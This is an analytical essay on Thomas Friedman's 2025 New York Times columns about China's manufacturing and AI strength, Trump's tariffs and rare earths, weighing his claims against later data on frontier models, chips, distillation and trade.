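# Thomas L. Friedman's 2025 columns on China, technology and the AI race

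## The trips and the columns

In 2025 the American journalist Thomas L. Friedman wrote a series of New York Times columns about how good China had become at making advanced goods, what President Trump was doing to the American economy, and what very capable artificial intelligence would mean for both countries. Friedman, the paper's foreign affairs columnist, joined it in 1981. He has won three Pulitzer Prizes and written seven books, including *From Beirut to Jerusalem*, which won the National Book Award. His columns appear in the Opinion section. He travels and interviews people as a reporter does, but he chooses what to include in order to persuade, and readers don't expect him to give the other side equal space.

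### Two trips in four months

By his own account, Friedman had been visiting Beijing and Shanghai for three decades. In 2019 he interviewed Ren Zhengfei, who founded the Chinese phone and telecoms equipment maker Huawei. In Huawei's transcript, *Interview de Ren Zhengfei par le journaliste du New York Times*, Friedman tells Ren that China and the United States used to trade in "surface things" such as clothes and shoes, but Huawei wanted to sell technology that reaches into streets, homes and bedrooms. He said the two countries did not yet have the trust needed for such a trade. His later argument about AI is largely the same, applied to more products.

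Friedman made the first of the two trips behind the columns in December 2024, between Trump's election victory and his second inauguration. He spent a week in Beijing and Shanghai with officials, economists and entrepreneurs. The people he quotes include Nicholas Burns, then the US ambassador; David Daokui Li, an economist at Tsinghua University; Jim McGregor, a business consultant who had lived in China for 30 years; and Eric Chen, whose materials company Kingwills competes with DuPont. Friedman learned the term "dark factory" over dinner, when a retired official told him about going to a factory to look at beds. She said someone had switched on the lights just for her, because robots did the work and didn't need light.

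Friedman returned to China in late March 2025 for the China Development Forum, a yearly conference in Beijing where Chinese leaders meet foreign executives and scholars. He and the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari both spoke there. In Shanghai he toured Huawei's new research campus. He visited the design lab of the electric-car maker Zeekr with Keith Bradsher, the Times's Beijing bureau chief, and met the head of Volkswagen's China business. He had breakfast with Han Shen Lin, an American who runs the China work of the Asia Group, a consultancy. Afterwards he also wrote and spoke about people he did not name: an engineer who used to work for Tesla, two professors who study the United States, and an American businessman with decades in China.

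Most of these people run, advise or study businesses and institutions that depend on contact between the two countries, so they have a reason to want it to continue. They also know things that few Americans know, because so many foreign executives left China during the pandemic and never returned. Friedman quotes no factory workers from either trip.

### The columns in order

Friedman had set out most of his themes before 2025. In *How Elon Musk and Taylor Swift Can Resolve U.S.-China Relations*, from December 2024, he wrote that China had leapt ahead in high-tech manufacturing while Americans were not looking, and he proposed a bargain. The United States would raise tariffs gradually and use the time to develop more manufacturers like Elon Musk. China would meanwhile let its people spend more on foreign entertainment, such as Taylor Swift's records, and on services at home, such as health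 care. He also wrote at length about China's weaknesses, including the housing slump, youth unemployment above 17%, and the people he met who did not dare speak their minds.

*What I Learned Most From My Trip to China*, from later that month, is about dangers that the United States and China share: runaway AI, climate change, and the disorder that spreads from collapsing states. Friedman thinks that only the two countries together can manage these. He called for a new version of the Shanghai Communiqué, the 1972 document in which the governments of Richard Nixon and Mao Zedong set terms for normal relations. He also described artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "a sentient machine" and put it perhaps five or seven years away. That description is misleading, because AGI usually means AI that matches or exceeds the most capable people across nearly all intellectual work, whether or not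 it can feel anything.

Three months later he had moved the date much closer. In his column of 25 March 2025, written in Beijing during the week of the forum, he quoted his colleague Kevin Roose, who expected AGI in 2026 or 2027, possibly sooner. Friedman wanted Trump and Xi Jinping to meet at once to discuss AI rather than tariffs or Taiwan. He compared joint control of AI to Cold War nuclear arms control and warned that without common standards neither country would dare to buy anything digital from the other. He wrote that he was "fully aware of how absurd it can sound" to ask the two governments to trust each other, a line the political scientist Mel Gurtov quotes in CounterPunch's *Embrace Russia, Contain China?* (2025). *Can U.S. and China Rebuild Trust on AI?* (2025), a reply to Friedman by Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, gives the column's date. Newspapers often retitle his columns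 when they reprint them, and the Oman Observer ran a shortened version of this one as *Create a global architecture of trust, governance over AI* (2025).

The best-known column, *I Just Saw the Future. It Was Not in America* (2025), came out on 2 April. People sometimes misquote the title as "It Was in China". Trump announced tariffs on imports from most countries the same day, which he called "Liberation Day". Friedman opens at the Huawei campus, which he sees as the company's answer to US export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips and related technology to Chinese buyers. He argues that China now makes goods cheaper, faster and better than its rivals and is putting AI into all its products, so tariffs alone will bring Americans only inflation and stagnation. He attributes China's industrial strength to its mix of education, skilled labour, suppliers and speed, which Jörg Wuttke,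 a former president of the EU Chamber of Commerce in China, calls the "China fitness club". He proposes that Chinese companies build factories in the United States through 50-50 joint ventures with American firms.

"AI" covers two things in this column. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as the best of those behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. AI in manufacturing is the use of AI and robots to design, make and run physical products. Friedman's scenes from China are nearly all about manufacturing, like the engineer's story of production lines where people must use AI "because my boss told me to". His example of a model developer is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that used far fewer specialized American chips. Its model is open-weight, which means anyone may download its parameters (the numbers set during training) and run it. A country could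 lead in AI for manufacturing and trail in frontier models, or the reverse. Friedman came close to this point in December, when he wrote that Chinese firms aimed their AI more at industry and surveillance and American firms at a broad range of uses, but he drops it in April.

Five days later, on 7 April, Friedman turned to diplomacy. The Hoover Institution (2025) lists the column under its Times title, *How Trump's Tariffs Play Right into China's Hands*; the Daily Herald, in Washington state, ran it as *Trump's global trade attacks play into China's hands*. Friedman complains that Trump set America against the whole world when he should have united the industrial democracies against China. Together, he argues, they could have told Beijing that it cannot make everything for everyone and pressed it to spend more on its own people.

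On 9 April Friedman recorded an interview of more than an hour with Ezra Klein, a Times colleague who hosts a podcast. Klein released it on 15 April as *Tom Friedman Thinks We're Getting China Dangerously Wrong* (2025). Friedman's columns that month mainly criticize Trump, but in the interview he criticizes both parties. He said that since Trump's first term it had more or less become "against the law" in Washington to say anything positive about China. As a result, he said, politicians had stopped going to see the country for themselves, and by his count only one congressional delegation had gone in six years.

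Klein shares much of this worry, but he put the case for the Washington consensus as its supporters would. Americans had expected trade to make China freer, but under Xi it grew more authoritarian. Then Russia's invasion of Ukraine showed the danger of depending on a hostile power for essential supplies. Friedman conceded a good deal. He had supported Trump's first-term tariffs himself, and on Chinese espionage he said that he just didn't know. He also made what he called a confession, that wherever he is when he writes about China, he is "always just writing about America". He wants China to serve as his "permanent Sputnik", after the 1957 Soviet satellite that frightened the United States into a great scientific effort.

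The remark is candid and useful to readers of the columns, because a writer who wants to alarm his countrymen into action has reason to pick the most impressive things he saw. When Klein asked what it is like to be in a dark factory, Friedman explained what such factories are and said that they exist all over China, but described no visit to one. Klein also disagreed with Friedman's view that the two countries will rise or fall together. He answered that countries can rise and fall separately, and mentioned Japan, which people once expected to be the next great power.

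Friedman uses China mostly as a contrast to the United States in *I Have Never Been More Afraid for My Country's Future* (2025), which appeared on the day Klein released the interview. He starts with a White House ceremony where Trump signed an order to support coal mining. He argues that Trump is throwing away what made the United States prosperous and respected, namely the rule of law, its allies, and the willingness of foreigners to lend it money and send it their brightest children. He adds that the Chinese government had by then spent ten years on "Made in China 2025", a plan to dominate industries such as batteries, robots and AI.

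He applied the same argument to one law on 3 July, in *How Trump's 'Big, Beautiful Bill' Will Make China Great Again* (2025). Congress had just passed a budget bill that quickly phases out tax credits for large solar and wind projects. AI data centres need enormous amounts of electricity, and Friedman argued that Republicans were stifling the quickest and cheapest way to supply it while China built rapidly. He also blamed progressive Democrats for behaving as though the country could give up fossil fuels without needing natural gas, nuclear power and new transmission lines during the transition.

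Friedman made AI his main subject again on 2 September in *The One Danger That Should Unite the U.S. and China*. He says he relied heavily on Craig Mundie, a former head of research and strategy at Microsoft. The two men expect AI to be built into every product, so that an American would have to trust Chinese AI before accepting a Chinese artificial hip. They also fear what criminals and terrorists could do with AI, and what it might do on its own. They want the two countries to keep competing but also to build a "trust adjudicator" into AI systems, a component that would check each action against law and shared ethics before allowing it. Friedman also made the case in the New York Times podcast *Tom Friedman's A.I. Nightmare*.

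The last of the 2025 columns on this theme, *Trump's China trade policy is a hot mess*, is dated 3 November. Trump and Xi had met in South Korea a few days earlier and agreed on a trade truce, which Trump rated 12 on a scale of 0 to 10. Friedman thought Trump had only got himself out of trouble he had caused. Trump had put huge tariffs on China, apparently without considering how it could retaliate, and Xi had then threatened to withhold rare earths, metals that manufacturers everywhere need. Friedman also faulted Xi, calling it "utterly reckless" for Beijing to respond to weak spending at home by building still more factories for export. He expected the threat over rare earths to make other countries look for substitutes.

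He has kept writing on the subject since then. In May 2026, a week before Trump and Xi were due to meet in Beijing, he published *The U.S. and China Have a Common Foe*, which compares the summit with Nixon's meeting with Mao.

### Three claims

Friedman tends to run his points together, often within a paragraph, but they come apart quite easily.

Friedman claims that China is strong at making things, improving them fast and putting AI into them. He does not claim that ordinary Chinese people are doing well, and repeatedly describes them as hoarding their savings after the housing crash and facing meagre pensions.

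He also claims that American policy is making America weaker. He objects that Trump imposed tariffs on everybody at once and kept changing them, while cutting the research, clean energy and alliances that the country would need while protected by tariffs. He does not object to tariffs as such, and in November 2025 he still thought it "more necessary today than ever" to reduce Chinese exports to the United States.

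And he claims that the two countries should work together, both in shared factories on American soil and in an agreement to control AI.

A reader can accept any of these arguments without the others. Many people in Washington agree that China is strong and conclude that the United States should keep Chinese companies out. Erratic tariffs or an electricity shortage would hurt Americans even if China were poor. The call to work together does depend on Chinese strength, but in two different ways. Shared factories make sense only if Chinese firms know how to do things that American firms do not. An agreement on AI requires only that China be close enough to the frontier that rules would fail without it, even if China has no lead in manufacturing.

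## Is China as strong as Friedman says?

Much of *I Just Saw the Future. It Was Not in America* is travel writing, but Friedman also argues that the "China fitness club" is why Huawei recovered after Washington began restricting sales of American technology to it in 2019. He says the club makes the country's other industries strong too, and that AI will now make Chinese industry even stronger.

Friedman offers some evidence for each step, but the quality varies. He relies on what he saw, what business people told him and statistics, some of which don't compare like with like.

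### Huawei

Huawei built its Lianqiu Lake campus in just over three years, with 104 buildings, a monorail, 100 cafés and room for 35,000 staff. The company has survived sanctions, and a visitor can fairly conclude that it has a lot of money and builds quickly.

But a tour of a company's campus shows a visitor what the company has spent money on, and little about what its researchers produce. Hosts choose what their guests see, and they won't show them faulty chips or stalled projects. The people Friedman met in China who didn't dare speak their minds are also unlikely to tell an American columnist that a prestigious project is going badly.

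Huawei's products and financial results are better evidence. In 2023 it released the Mate 60, a phone with an advanced chip that the sanctions should have kept it from obtaining. It has also developed its own operating system, and Friedman cites a Wall Street Journal report that its net profit more than doubled in 2023. But the company was recovering from what he calls massive losses, and it had the Chinese government's help. Phone chips also differ from the chips used to train AI models. Huawei's survival therefore doesn't show that the restrictions failed altogether.

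The most convincing evidence is the car market figures in the December 2024 column, because they reflect business results that were not staged to impress a visitor. General Motors had just written down the value of its Chinese business by more than $5 billion. Sales at its joint venture there had fallen 59% in eleven months, to about 371,000 cars, while the Chinese company BYD sold more than ten times as many electric and hybrid cars.

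### The fitness club

Friedman says that China produces some 3.5 million graduates a year in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), about as many as the United States produces in all subjects, from two-year associate degrees up to doctorates. The comparison is odd because the American total includes subjects such as nursing and history. He also doesn't say whether the Chinese figure includes short vocational courses. If it does, many of the 3.5 million are technicians. China also has about four times as many people as the United States, so it would have about four times as many STEM graduates even if the two countries educated young people in the same way.

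None of this weakens his point much, because it depends on the total. A company hiring a thousand battery engineers cares how many there are, whatever their share of the population. Friedman concedes that many Chinese engineers fall short of MIT's standard, but says the best are world class. His rare earths example is stronger evidence than the headline number. In China, 39 universities train specialists for that industry, while American and European universities have mostly offered only occasional courses.

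Friedman's main source on speed is Eric Chen of Kingwills, who told him that the firm upgrades some products every 30 days and can set up a new production line in six months, while foreign competitors can take five or six years to build a factory. But setting up a production line is a much smaller job than building a factory, and Chen was describing his own rivals. Still, GM's troubles suggest he is right that Chinese firms move faster.

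The comparison of car chargers is much worse. Huawei officials said that the company had installed 100,000 fast chargers in China in 2024. Friedman compares this with 214 working chargers in the United States, a ratio of almost 470 to one. But the 214 are only the chargers from one federal programme, which had been slow to get going after Congress set aside $7.5 billion for it in 2021. The United States had roughly 50,000 public fast chargers at the end of 2024, most of them built by Tesla and other companies without that programme. If Huawei's own count is right, it installed about twice as many in a year as the whole of the United States had, which would still be remarkable for one company.

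It is also unclear how much of China's success the fitness club explains. In December 2024 Friedman reported that net lending by Chinese banks to domestic industry had grown from $83 billion in 2019 to $670 billion in 2023. He also wrote that Beijing subsidizes its companies heavily and deliberately holds down consumer spending. By April 2025 he had reduced most of this to a remark that China did "cheat, copy and force technology transfers". The omission matters because he wants Americans to build their own fitness club, and better schools and denser supplier networks won't be enough if cheap credit accounts for much of China's success.

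### A third of the world's manufacturing

In other columns Friedman says that China accounts for about a third of world manufacturing. Citing the writer Noah Smith, he says the share was 6% in 2000 and that the UN's industrial development agency projects it will reach 45% by 2030. A speaker in a discussion published by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank in Washington, put China's share of world manufacturing at 30% and its share of world consumption at 13%.

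The projection looks too high. China's share of world manufacturing rose by about 24 percentage points in 25 years, or roughly one a year. To get from 30% to 45% between 2026 and 2030, it would have to rise by nearly four a year, just as other countries are putting up barriers to China's exports. But Friedman's argument doesn't depend on the 45% figure, because a country with 30% of the world's manufacturing is already a formidable competitor.

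### Frontier models

Being "ahead in AI" can mean having the best models, making the best chips, or using AI the most in factories. The evidence on China differs for each.

The United States leads in frontier models. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into a single index of capability. Every model that topped the index from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek's new V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind.

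China came closest to matching the best American AI models in July 2026, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that ranks models, placed it third in the world, behind one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it cost 40% less than the model that had been Anthropic's flagship until June. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thought the American lead had shrunk to perhaps three to five months, from an earlier estimate of six to nine months that was itself debated. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, went further and titled his report "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

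Kimi K3 was strong in some areas and weak in others. The Decoder reported that it was the first Chinese model to top a ranking of front-end coding, which means building the part of a website that users see. People vote for the result they prefer in this test. On the hardest questions in FrontierMath, a set of expert-level maths problems, it got about 39% right, while some American models got close to 90%. British and American government institutes also found that it was much worse at hacking than the leading American models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

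Since then the Americans have pulled away again. Qi Ruifeng, a Chinese AI entrepreneur, discusses the latest Artificial Analysis ranking in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American large models ahead again?", 2026). No Chinese model is in the top ten. The best, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is twelfth with 47 points, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 65. The same Kimi model ranked fourth before Artificial Analysis revised the test in late October, so part of its fall comes from that change. The new version has more real software engineering, more scientific research tasks and more unpublished questions. Qi thinks this makes it a fairer measure because it now tests whether a model can work alone on something difficult for a long time. The July results for Kimi K3 also suggest a weakness on difficult work, since it did best where people judged the look of a web page and worst on hard mathematics.

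Small percentages can make the gap between American and Chinese AI seem smaller than it is. Stanford University's AI Index put the gap at 2.7% in April 2026, according to Caixin Global (2026), and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-run China Daily, put it at around 3% in October. Epoch AI found that in early 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points, on an index where the leaders scored a little over 150. That gap is only about 5%, but it is roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or four months of progress.

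China leads in open-weight models. In a September 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis, archived by the newsletter The Code, the five strongest open-weight models were all Chinese and came from four different developers. The top two scored 44, while the leading American models scored 53. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Mehran Gul (2026) contrasts three leading American labs with a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese developers. His point has some force, because DeepSeek was the company to watch when Friedman was writing, and by the summer of 2026 it was Moonshot.

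### Distillation

Friedman wrote that DeepSeek showed China's innovators could "grow their own" model. But American companies say that Chinese developers got much of their models' ability by distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

Qi explains why this has become so useful. The most valuable training material for a model that has to do long tasks is a record of how a very good model does them, for example how it reads through a large program, finds the fault, plans a repair, runs the tests and tries again after failing. Such records are expensive to create from scratch, but a developer with access to Claude or GPT can generate them in bulk.

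In February 2026 Anthropic said that teams linked to DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, had used about 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September it reported activity on a larger scale. These are Anthropic's own findings about its competitors, and Qi notes that the Chinese companies have not publicly confirmed all the details. He credits DeepSeek with a good deal of original engineering, and says nobody can yet tell how much distillation contributed to any one model.

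Some indirect evidence now suggests that distillation contributed quite a lot to Chinese models. The Chinese developer Z.AI planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but did not. One person familiar with the matter partly blamed better American safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The safeguards could hardly have delayed the model unless Z.AI was counting on outputs from American models.

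While distillation was easy, Chinese developers could use each better American model to improve their own. Now American companies are blocking distillation while using their best models to develop the next ones. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, estimated that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, probably in large part because the company uses its models this way. Qi worries that if this continues, the gap could widen instead of staying at a few months, though he says there isn't yet enough evidence to show that this is happening.

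### Chips

China's position is weakest in the chips that train AI models, and Friedman's account of Huawei's recovery would mislead readers who took it to cover them. Chinese developers still want American chips. Axios reported that some have bought restricted Nvidia chips from smugglers. Others have rented them in data centres outside China, which the export controls long allowed.

On 19 November 2026 the US Commerce Department closed much of that gap with a rule requiring a licence before overseas data centres can supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but people familiar with its plans told The Business Times that it expects to need a year or longer if it loses all overseas computing. Z.AI's delayed model may slip into 2027 for the same reason. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms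 Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes an industry under pressure from both the US government and American competitors. Gul's deep bench of developers looks less secure as a result, since losing chips and distillation would hurt all of them together.

These reports rely largely on unnamed sources, and a licence requirement is not a total ban. But if Huawei could make enough chips as good as Nvidia's, Moonshot would not need to rent Nvidia chips abroad and would not expect to lose six months without them.

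Export controls may be slowing Chinese AI now, but they may also help create a strong rival to Nvidia later. The consultant Jim McGregor told Friedman that Trump had been China's "Sputnik moment", because the pressure of his first term persuaded Beijing to do without American technology. By the end of 2026, though, there was more evidence of the slowdown than of such a rival.

Chinese developers have tried to make do with fewer resources. In late November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters, and said that its new design lets it match models three or four times as large. Chinese models used to stand out for their low cost, but Qi points out that some models from OpenAI and Google are now both highly capable and cheap per task.

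### AI in manufacturing

Friedman's case is strongest on factories. In *China, the United States, and the AI Race* (October 2025), Michael Froman, then president of the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that China installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, compared with about 34,000 in the United States. China bought more than the rest of the world combined, had about 2 million in use, and now makes most of its new ones. Stanford's 2026 index still showed China ahead in robots, according to Caixin Global.

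Robots don't necessarily use AI, however. An arm that repeats the same weld all day is following a fixed program. This also weakens Friedman's evidence from "dark factories". He quotes a China Daily article saying that "programmed robots" run them entirely, but that kind of automation long predates DeepSeek. His other evidence is the retired official's story about the bed factory, and Chen's target of using no labour in production or storage within three years, which doesn't show that such a factory exists yet.

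Figures for AI use are less reliable than the robot counts. China's industry ministry estimated that more than 60% of large manufacturers would have adopted some form of AI by the end of 2025, and the government wants AI in every key sector by 2035. "Some form" could mean a single camera that checks for scratches, and both managers and officials with a target to meet have reason to count generously. The young engineer who had worked for Tesla told Friedman that his colleagues say, "I will use A.I., even if I don't know how right now." That is good evidence that Chinese companies are keen to use AI, but it doesn't show that AI has made anything cheaper or better, and neither column gives figures that would.

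Froman suggests that the two countries may be pursuing different goals. The Americans are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on ever larger models in the hope of reaching AGI, while China, "by choice or by necessity", concentrates on using smaller systems in physical production. If he is right, the chip shortage hurts China's industrial use of AI less than it hurts Moonshot, because a system that inspects refrigerators doesn't need as much computing power as a frontier model.

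### Is China a peer?

Friedman mainly claimed that China was strong in using AI in manufacturing. He praised DeepSeek, but he never said that China had the best models. He said that Huawei had found a way around the chip ban, and his examples were phones.

Some of his readers went further. The economist Dean Baker, in *Thomas Friedman on China*, praised the column for recognising that China is "now number one as a technological power", and added that it is "even or ahead in AI". His view is well supported for electric cars, batteries and solar panels, which he also mentions. For frontier models he was wrong in 2025, when every leader on Epoch's index was American, and he is wrong at the end of 2026. The AI claim was closest to true for some weeks in the summer of 2026. It is true of open-weight models, and it may well be true if "AI" means robots and other factory machinery.

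David Harsanyi (2026), in *China is not our peer*, takes the opposite view in the Washington Examiner, a conservative publication. He calls the idea that China is America's peer wishful or misguided, as long as the United States keeps a free and open economy. The December rankings and the shortage of chips support him. But China does 30% of the world's manufacturing and installs almost nine times as many robots as the United States, so it seems to be at least a peer in manufacturing. His condition is also closer to Friedman's view than the headline suggests, because Friedman criticizes Trump largely for making the United States less open.

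Friedman doesn't think China is bound to win either. He says he came home in December 2024 "as impressed with China's weaknesses" as with its strengths. He contrasts the fear he encountered there with the China of 15 years earlier. In April he wrote that people who challenge the Communist Party are arrested and disappear as fast as everything else happens in the country. He also says the government's preference for party ideology and state-owned companies is driving some of the most talented private innovators to move themselves, their families or their money to Japan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

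Friedman links China's robot boom to one of the country's weaknesses, its falling number of births. The number of babies born each year fell from 18 million to 9 million in seven years, and the population may shrink by 100 million by 2050. Factories will need robots because they won't find enough workers. The boom is therefore partly a response to a labor shortage, though that doesn't make the robots less productive.

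Chinese companies produced Kimi K3 and a BYD car that sells for under $10,000 despite repression, so repression can't be preventing innovation in the short run. The departures could do more harm, particularly in frontier AI, where a few exceptional researchers can matter a lot. Friedman doesn't say how many people are leaving, so readers can't judge whether China is losing a few rich families or a good part of its next generation of founders.

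## Do Trump's policies weaken the United States?

Friedman supports some tariffs on China. In April 2025 he wrote that he had agreed with Trump's first-term tariffs because Beijing was keeping out American goods and services. For example, he wrote, China stalled American credit card companies for years, until its own payment apps had over 90% of the market. A shop in a Beijing railway station still wouldn't take his Visa card unless he linked it to one of those apps. He would accept new tariffs on Chinese goods that enter through Mexico and Vietnam, and he thinks Trump is right to press China to consume more.

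Friedman supported Trump's first-term tariffs, but in December 2024 he wrote that they and Trump's "relentless China bashing" had "lit a fire under Beijing" to dominate electric cars and robots. If so, a policy he supported helped to create the rival he now worries about. The tariffs also won little in return. China promised in Trump's first term to buy more American goods, but the economist Paul Krugman points out in *We're Number Two!* that it never came close to doing so.

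Judging by Friedman's own columns, Trump probably sped up a plan that China already had. "Made in China 2025" dates from 2015, before Trump took office. Bank lending to industry surged after Beijing tightened property lending in 2020, when the banks presumably needed other borrowers. This timing makes Friedman's support for the first tariffs easier to defend, but it also means that pressure from Washington matters less to China's rise than he sometimes suggests.

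### Tariffs and factories

Friedman first argues that tariffs alone won't bring factories back. A tariff makes imports more expensive, so American producers can charge more. He accepts that this may work quickly for a simple commodity like steel. But a car contains parts from suppliers in many countries, and a tariff on everything makes those parts more expensive too. An American carmaker would be protected from foreign competition but pay more for parts, and would need years to find or build replacements at home. Companies are also unlikely to start looking for or building replacements if they think the tariff may change next week.

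Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, has made the administration's case that other governments have used subsidies and low wages to build more factories than the world needs, weakening American manufacturing. Leaders have complained about this overcapacity at repeated international meetings without result, so he wants tariffs to let American manufacturers compete on equal terms, according to China Money Network's *U.S. Proposes New Tariffs on China and 13 Other Trade Partners* (2026). Friedman agrees with much of this diagnosis about China.

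The White House says Trump's policies are working. In early November 2026, it claimed that the country had added 72,000 manufacturing jobs that year and nearly 112,000 factory construction jobs since Trump took office, according to EconoTimes' *White House Says U.S. Manufacturing Added 72,000 Jobs in 2026* (2026). Later official figures show that manufacturers had added 117,000 jobs between December 2025 and November 2026, according to 每日经济新闻's *美国11月制造业就业人数增加1.3万人 半导体行业增加3000人* (2026), a Chinese business daily's summary of the American data. Smith's *November Jobs Report* (2026) notes that manufacturers added 13,000 jobs in November, while the economy as a whole lost 6,000.

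But 117,000 jobs is less than 1% of the manufacturing workforce, and December 2025 was the low point, eight months after "Liberation Day". Counting from that month leaves out the months when the tariffs were highest. In *A Manufacturing Employment Recovery?*, the economist Menzie Chinn (2026) also questions how real the recovery is. Figures from ADP, a payroll company, show almost no change over the last eight months, and even the official series shows very little recovery among production workers.

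The new jobs are also hard to credit to the tariffs because they appeared while the tariffs were shrinking. In *The Trump Tariffs, Round IV*, Paul Krugman (2026) estimates that the average tax on imports was about 2.5% before April 2025, would have reached about 20% at the rates Trump first announced, and was down to about 7% by November 2026. It fell partly because of the courts and partly because companies obtained exemptions, above all AI companies importing chips from Asia. The AI boom may also explain some of the new jobs, since makers of semiconductors and other electronic components accounted for 3,000 of November's 13,000.

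Friedman predicted that tariffs without a domestic "fitness club" would bring "just inflation and stagnation". York and Durante of the Tax Foundation, a Washington think tank, estimate that the tariffs cost the average household $1,000 in 2025 and $840 in 2026. They expect the new tariffs to make the economy 0.4% smaller in the long run. These losses are real but far from stagnation, and unemployment fell from 4.5% to 4.0% in the year to November 2026. Friedman was writing about 20% tariffs, though, and the country ended up with 7%.

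The tariffs reduced Chinese sales to Americans. *More Method than Madness* (Minxin Pei, 2025) reports that China's exports to the United States were nearly 21% lower between April and June 2025 than a year earlier. But the tariffs did not reduce China's exports overall. The Straits Times (2026), in *China's trade surplus soars past $1 trillion as AI boom powers exports*, reports that exports in October 2026 were 35.2% higher than a year before, and that the trade surplus for the first ten months of the year was $1.04 trillion. Much of the growth came from equipment for the worldwide build-out of AI. So the tariffs shifted some Chinese goods to other customers, and demand for AI hardware then outweighed their effect.

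### Rare earths and the missing allies

The second charge is that Trump wasted America's best leverage over China by putting tariffs on American allies too. China accounts for about a third of world manufacturing but only 13% of consumption, so it relies on other countries to buy its surplus. Friedman reasons that Europe, Japan, Brazil and Indonesia therefore have a similar complaint to the United States. If the industrial democracies had jointly threatened to limit imports from China, it would have had few other rich customers.

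When Trump added 10% to tariffs on Chinese goods in February 2025, Pei writes, Beijing answered with moderate tariffs and with export controls on five metals, including tungsten. On 2 April Trump added another 34%. China matched it within two days and put strict controls on seven rare earths. On 10 April the American rate reached 145%. China raised its own to 125%, and together the tariffs amounted to an embargo in both directions. Talks in Geneva in May produced a truce, and further rounds in London and Stockholm maintained it. In the autumn China threatened wider rare earth controls. On 30 October Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, where China postponed those controls for a year in return for lower American tariffs and a delay to some new bans on technology exports.

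Friedman explains the outcome with three figures from Goldman Sachs. China mines 69% of the world's rare earths, refines 92% and makes 98% of the magnets that contain them. The refining and magnet shares matter most, because a country that opens its own mine may still have to send the ore to China, and without the magnets its factories can't make most electric car motors or many drones, radars and missiles.

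Friedman suspects that Trump overlooked this danger but admits he can't confirm it. Trump did have warnings. Friedman wrote in December 2024 that China might respond to very high tariffs by cutting off supplies that were available almost nowhere else, and the February controls showed that Beijing was willing to do it.

Krugman said of Busan that "if this was a trade war, China won". But Pei thinks China lost economically, because it sold less to the United States and faced higher tariffs than before, while Xi came out politically stronger. He also argues that the April tariffs left Xi no choice but to retaliate forcefully, which supports Friedman's advice to negotiate with Beijing quietly and at length.

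Friedman is less convincing on what the allies could have done. A united front could have denied China more customers, but it would not have had more rare earths. If China refines 92% of them, Germany and Japan are as exposed as the United States, and China could have threatened them all at once. Krugman notes that earlier American governments also failed to fix this dependence. The allies might have shared the cost of mines and refineries, but these take years to build and would not have helped in April 2025.

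The allies did not side with China either, though Friedman had feared the Europeans might. The Australian Financial Review's *My China trip made one thing clear about the global trade war* describes how Chinese hosts that April urged an Australian visitor to join a front of free traders against Washington. The answer disappointed them, because Beijing had lifted the last of its own punitive measures against Australia only six months before. The Straits Times reported that by November 2026 the European Union had an agreement with Beijing to limit exports of Chinese hybrid cars, and its leaders were calling for more curbs. The backlash Friedman predicted against Chinese exports has begun without American leadership, which is evidence that the common interest he described exists and can survive considerable rudeness from Washington.

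In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency powers law Trump had used for his largest tariffs does not allow a president to impose tariffs at all. Wiseman (2026) reports in *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall* that monthly revenue from import taxes fell from a peak of $31.4 billion in October 2025 to $22 billion by March. The government also has to repay importers, and Rogelberg (2026), in *Despite Trump administration’s efforts to limit tariff refunds*, puts the sum at $166 billion.

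Trump first replaced the lost tariffs with a general 10% tariff, which the law limits to 150 days. In July he imposed tariffs on 60 economies under Section 301 of a 1974 trade act, which requires the government to find that a country trades unfairly. The rating agency Fitch calculated that the average tariff rate then fell from 9.4% to 7.4%, as reported in Business Today's *US Effective Tariff Rate Falls To 7.4%* (2026). About half of that fall came from the new policy, and the rest came from Americans buying more electronics and semiconductors, which are largely exempt.

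On 25 November 2026 the administration proposed another round of tariffs, on 14 economies that supply roughly three-fifths of American imports, according to Marketplace's *White House announces new tariffs on China, EU, and more* (2026). China would pay 20%, and the European Union, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which are also accused of overproducing, would pay 15%. The gap is wider than five points because the Chinese rate would be added to older tariffs, taking some products above 40%. Greer told CNBC that, on net, "it really will just top up a few percentage points", as quoted in Inquisitr's *Trump administration proposes 20% duty on most Chinese imports* (2026). Even so, China and Japan both protested within a day, according to MPR News' *China and other U.S. trading partners hit back* (2026), whereas Friedman wanted Japan to join the United States in complaining about China.

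Canada has fared worse than most countries. In September 2026, Trump banned some Canadian imports in disputes over cars, dairy products and alcohol, according to McClelland and Wong's *TPC Tariff Tracker* (2026).

US relations with China have been calmer than those with some allies. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May and in Washington in September, when the two sides proposed $60 billion of reciprocal tariff cuts. In November they extended their truce by two months. The trade specialists Soumaya Keynes and Chad Bown told Fortune (2026) that the May summit had left the central economic conflict unresolved, and China's growing surplus suggests they were right.

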